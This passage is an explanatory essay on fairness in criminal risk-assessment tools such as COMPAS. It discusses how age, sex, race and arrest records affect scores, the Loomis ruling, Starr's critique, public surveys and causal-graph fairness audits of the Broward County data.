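A judge can consistently believe that James is less blameworthy than an older man and more likely to offend again. Stevenson and Slobogin point out that nobody thinks youth makes a person *more* blameworthy, but a risk score can accidentally make a young person seem so, because "high risk of violence" sounds like a judgment of character. Suppose a judge would give an older man with a low score 24 months. For James, the judge takes off six months because he is young, then adds eight because his score makes him seem vicious.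 James gets 26 months, so his youth has added two months to his sentence when the judge meant it to shorten it.

A judge may not realise that a score comes mostly from the defendant's age. In Virginia, the risk worksheet for fraud and larceny adds 21 points for being 18 rather than 50, but only 15 for three or more adult felony convictions. Only 29% of Virginia judges surveyed said they were very familiar with their state's tool. Stevenson and Slobogin recommend telling the judge which three facts contributed most to each score. The judge would then see that James's score came mostly from his age and Carl's from his record, but would still have to decide how much James's age should count.

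### Whether everyone's turn comes

*Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, says that legal scholars had hardly discussed the use of youth in risk scores. The usual defence of using age is that everyone passes through every age. On this view, a rule that is harsh on 19-year-olds and lenient towards 50-year-olds treats people equally over a lifetime, whereas a rule that is harsh on Black people never becomes lenient towards them. Age does differ from race in this way, since an 18-year-old will grow older without doing anything.

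However, the defence assumes that people face the rule at every age. If police arrest James only once, at 18, his youth raises his score, and he never benefits from the lower score he would get at 50. Carl's age lowers his score at 40, but if he was 18 before courts used these scores, his youth never counted against him in one. Time in jail may also do more lasting damage at 18, when it can interrupt school or a first job.

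Adding points for youth can also burden one race more than another. Suppose police arrest 100 of every 1,000 Black men and 50 of every 1,000 white men at age 19, but 20 of every 1,000 in both groups at 45. Every man who lives long enough will be both ages, but twice as large a share of Black men as of white men will have a court add points for their youth.

The defence fails completely for one input to the violence score, the age at which a person was first found guilty. If a man was first found guilty at 15, this input will still be 15 when he is 50. It reflects his past conduct as well as his age, so there may be another reason to use it.

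Age seems more acceptable than race mainly because it does not permanently divide people into groups and is a strong predictor. Neither reason depends on whether people can control their age. The first reason better supports small differences in treatment, such as how often someone reports to a probation officer, than an extra year in prison.

### Eric Loomis and the use of sex

Wisconsin adopted COMPAS for its corrections officers in 2012. The following year, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and his risk scores, and sentenced him to eleven years, six in prison and five under supervision.

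Loomis appealed, partly because COMPAS took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court ruled against him. It reasoned that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have a certain record, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women reoffend. A score that ignored sex would put everyone with that record at 30%. Including sex corrects the error for both groups, but it also raises each of these men's scores by 10 points because of what other men have done.

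Loomis replied that even an accurate generalisation can be unconstitutional. He cited a 1976 case in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. That case concerned equal protection, the guarantee under which judges ask whether a trait is immutable, but Loomis had claimed only a due process violation. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin therefore did not decide whether using sex denied him equal protection. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on his sex.

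The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment, then compared each person with others of the same sex. These two methods could have opposite effects. Suppose women's raw scores are generally lower, and a particular raw score is higher than 65% of men's and 85% of women's. A man with that score would get a 7 and a woman a 9. This resembles Roemer's ranking within types, but it is an odd way to predict crime, because the woman gets the higher score even though women reoffend less often. If the state was right, the court's argument about accuracy does not obviously support what COMPAS did.

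The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may be one factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, but not the deciding one. The two decisions are hard to separate, because a judge who decides that someone cannot safely stay in the community has usually decided to imprison them. In Loomis's case, the judge said he would have given the same sentence without the scores.

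### Starr's objection

Sonja Starr, a law professor, objects to using sex, age, poverty, family background or neighbourhood to decide whether to imprison someone and for how long. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014), she says most people would be shocked if a judge announced a longer sentence because a defendant was poor or grew up without a stable family. She argues that a score based on those facts does the same thing in scientific language. At least 20 states were then using such scores in some sentencing decisions. In a newspaper article that year, *Sentencing, by the Numbers*, Starr reported that the U.S. attorney general, Eric Holder, had also criticised the practice.

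Starr argues that people have a constitutional right to be treated as individuals, so a court may not punish a man more because men in general reoffend more. But every prediction relies on what other people have done. If a man's three burglaries raise his score, it is because other people with three burglaries often reoffended. Starr could answer that he at least committed the burglaries. That is a good reason to hold them against him when deciding what he deserves, but it does not make the prediction more individual.

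Two of her other arguments avoid this difficulty. She finds that the disputed facts add little accuracy to a score that already uses criminal history. This may be true of poverty or family background, but age accounts for so much of the COMPAS violence score that removing it would change many people's scores.

She also argues that the scores measure the wrong thing, because a judge needs to know how a sentence would change someone's risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 50% chance of reoffending if they stay in the community. Prison might reduce the chance to 40% for one and raise it to 60% for the other because of the people he meets there. Both would score 50, which would not help the judge choose between prison and probation for either of them.

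A small experiment by Starr suggests that risk scores can make people care more about risk and less about blame. She was testing the defenders' claim that judges have always guessed at risk and that scores merely improve the guess. Given two versions of the same crime, people who saw only the facts gave the longer sentence to the more blameworthy defendant, while people who also saw risk scores gave it to the other defendant, whose score was higher. Starr notes that real judges might behave differently.

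### Conduct and police attention

Unlike age, a record of past arrests depends partly on what a person chooses to do. It also depends on where the police look for crime and whom they stop. If race affects either of these, or affects conduct through schools or jobs, then past arrests are a mediator between race and the risk score.

Suppose Marcus, who is Black, has three past arrests. If he had been white and behaved the same way, the police would have arrested him twice. If he had also had the schooling and work that being white would have brought him, he would have committed fewer offences and been arrested once. His risk score is 3 plus his number of past arrests, and the court detains anyone with a score of 6 or more until trial.

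| Paths from race to the score that the rule forbids | Arrests counted | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the direct path | 3 | 6 | Detain |
| Also the path through policing | 2 | 5 | Release |
| Also the path through schooling and work | 1 | 4 | Release |

The court has treated Marcus fairly if the path through arrests is permitted, because it would also have detained a white man with three arrests. But if the path through policing is forbidden, the court has wronged him. Counterfactual fairness requires what the last row describes.

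The middle row fits the idea of control best, since Marcus chose to offend but did not choose where the police patrolled. It is also the hardest to calculate, because the file records his arrests, but no file records the offences that he, or a white man like him, committed without being caught.

Testing a risk score's accuracy does not correct for differences in policing, because researchers usually learn that someone has reoffended from a new arrest or charge. Suppose 30 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and police catch half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and a fifth in the other. The records will show 15 reoffenders in the first and 6 in the second. A model that predicts those records perfectly will rate the first neighbourhood as two and a half times as risky. Records of serious violence are probably less affected, because victims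 report it wherever the police are, so a court could reduce the problem by ignoring arrests for minor drug offences.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The Wisconsin court responded by requiring reports to warn judges that some studies had questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk. The court noted a concern that this often happens because of facts outside the offenders' control, such as family background and education. The warning does not specify how much a judge should lower Marcus's score of 6.

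### What the public thinks fair

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Nina Grgić-Hlača and three co-authors surveyed 576 members of the public about which facts a risk tool may use, with a scenario based on COMPAS. For each input, they asked whether using it was fair and about eight properties that might explain the answer. These included whether the person had chosen it, whether it was relevant, whether the court could measure it reliably, whether it was private, and whether it caused crime.

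The researchers could predict whether someone would call an input fair more than 85% of the time, using that person's views on the eight properties. Choice was therefore one consideration among several, much as it is in the law. People often disagreed about which inputs were fair. Since the same properties predicted most people's answers, much of the disagreement may be about facts, such as whether having criminal friends leads someone into crime. Evidence could reduce that kind of disagreement.

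In a later survey, *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people's political views and their own experience of the bail system affected which inputs they thought fair for bail decisions. A panel balanced by race and sex could therefore still give a one-sided answer if its members shared political views or if none had been through a bail hearing.

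### Two graphs of the same court records

Experts also disagree about the facts, because the records do not show which causal graph is right. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, used the Broward County data to measure the effects of race, age and sex on the COMPAS score for any new crime. They used an algorithm to infer a graph from the data, then settled the doubtful arrows with background knowledge, such as that past arrests come before the current charge. They allowed for hidden common causes wherever these were possible.

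The resulting graph has no causal path from race to the score, so the effect of race is exactly zero and COMPAS counts as counterfactually fair to Black defendants. Yet Black defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a score above 5. In the graph, the whole gap comes from back-door paths, which run through causes that race and the score share. The graph omits Marcus's path, which runs from race through policing to arrests to the score, so no calculation based on the graph could show that the police had treated him unfairly.

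Rho and colleagues argue that the back-door gap should also count as unfair, because software that can infer where people live could use that information to discriminate. They also warn that another algorithm might have produced a different graph.

Age does have a path to the score in their graph, but they could estimate its effect only roughly. By one measure, the direct effect of being over 30 rather than under 30 on the chance of a high score was between −24 and +0.1 percentage points. By another measure of the same path, it was between −0.4 and +10. The effect through past arrests was clearer, an increase of 5 to 24 points, perhaps because older people have had more time to be arrested. Part of the imprecision comes from using only two age groups, which treats an 18-year-old the same as a 29-year-old. Equivant says that age is an input to its violence score, so publishing the formulas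 would establish age's direct effect far better than this kind of audit.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, propose using many graphs instead of one. They resampled the Broward County records 100 times and used an algorithm to infer graphs from each sample, which gave 352 graphs. They required only that race, age and sex come before all other variables and not affect one another. They trained three models of their own to predict reoffending, without race as an input, and used every graph to work out what each white defendant's file would have contained if that defendant had been Black.

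| | Rho and colleagues | Valério and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they audited | The COMPAS score | Three models of their own |
| Hidden common causes of race and arrests | Allowed | Ruled out |
| Effect of being Black | Zero | Turns 27% to 42% of white defendants' low-risk predictions into high-risk ones |

The audits test different things, but the second row probably explains much of the contrast. Race and past arrests are associated in the data, and if there are no hidden causes and race comes before arrests, that association must be an effect of race.

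The 352 graphs gave very similar results. For one of the three models, the whole range rounded to 28.8%. The choice among these graphs therefore seems to matter little, but they all assume there are no hidden causes, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

*Causal Humility* suggests attaching a "Causal Card" to any claim about fairness. The card records the claim, the graphs behind it, what they leave out, and whether the result holds under other plausible graphs. It also labels the claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and states what the institution will do about it. Each claim gets its own label, so the same audit could label a claim about one trait stable and a claim about another unresolved.

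For COMPAS, the claim "race has no effect on the score" would become "we found no path from race to the score in a graph that allows hidden common causes". The card would label this finding assumption-sensitive and list police patrols and unrecorded offences among the factors left out. A court could still use the score while someone looked for better evidence, but it could not cite the audit as proof that the score was fair. The most useful evidence would probably be people's survey answers about crimes they have committed, matched to their arrest records, because these could show how often police arrest Black and white people for the same conduct.
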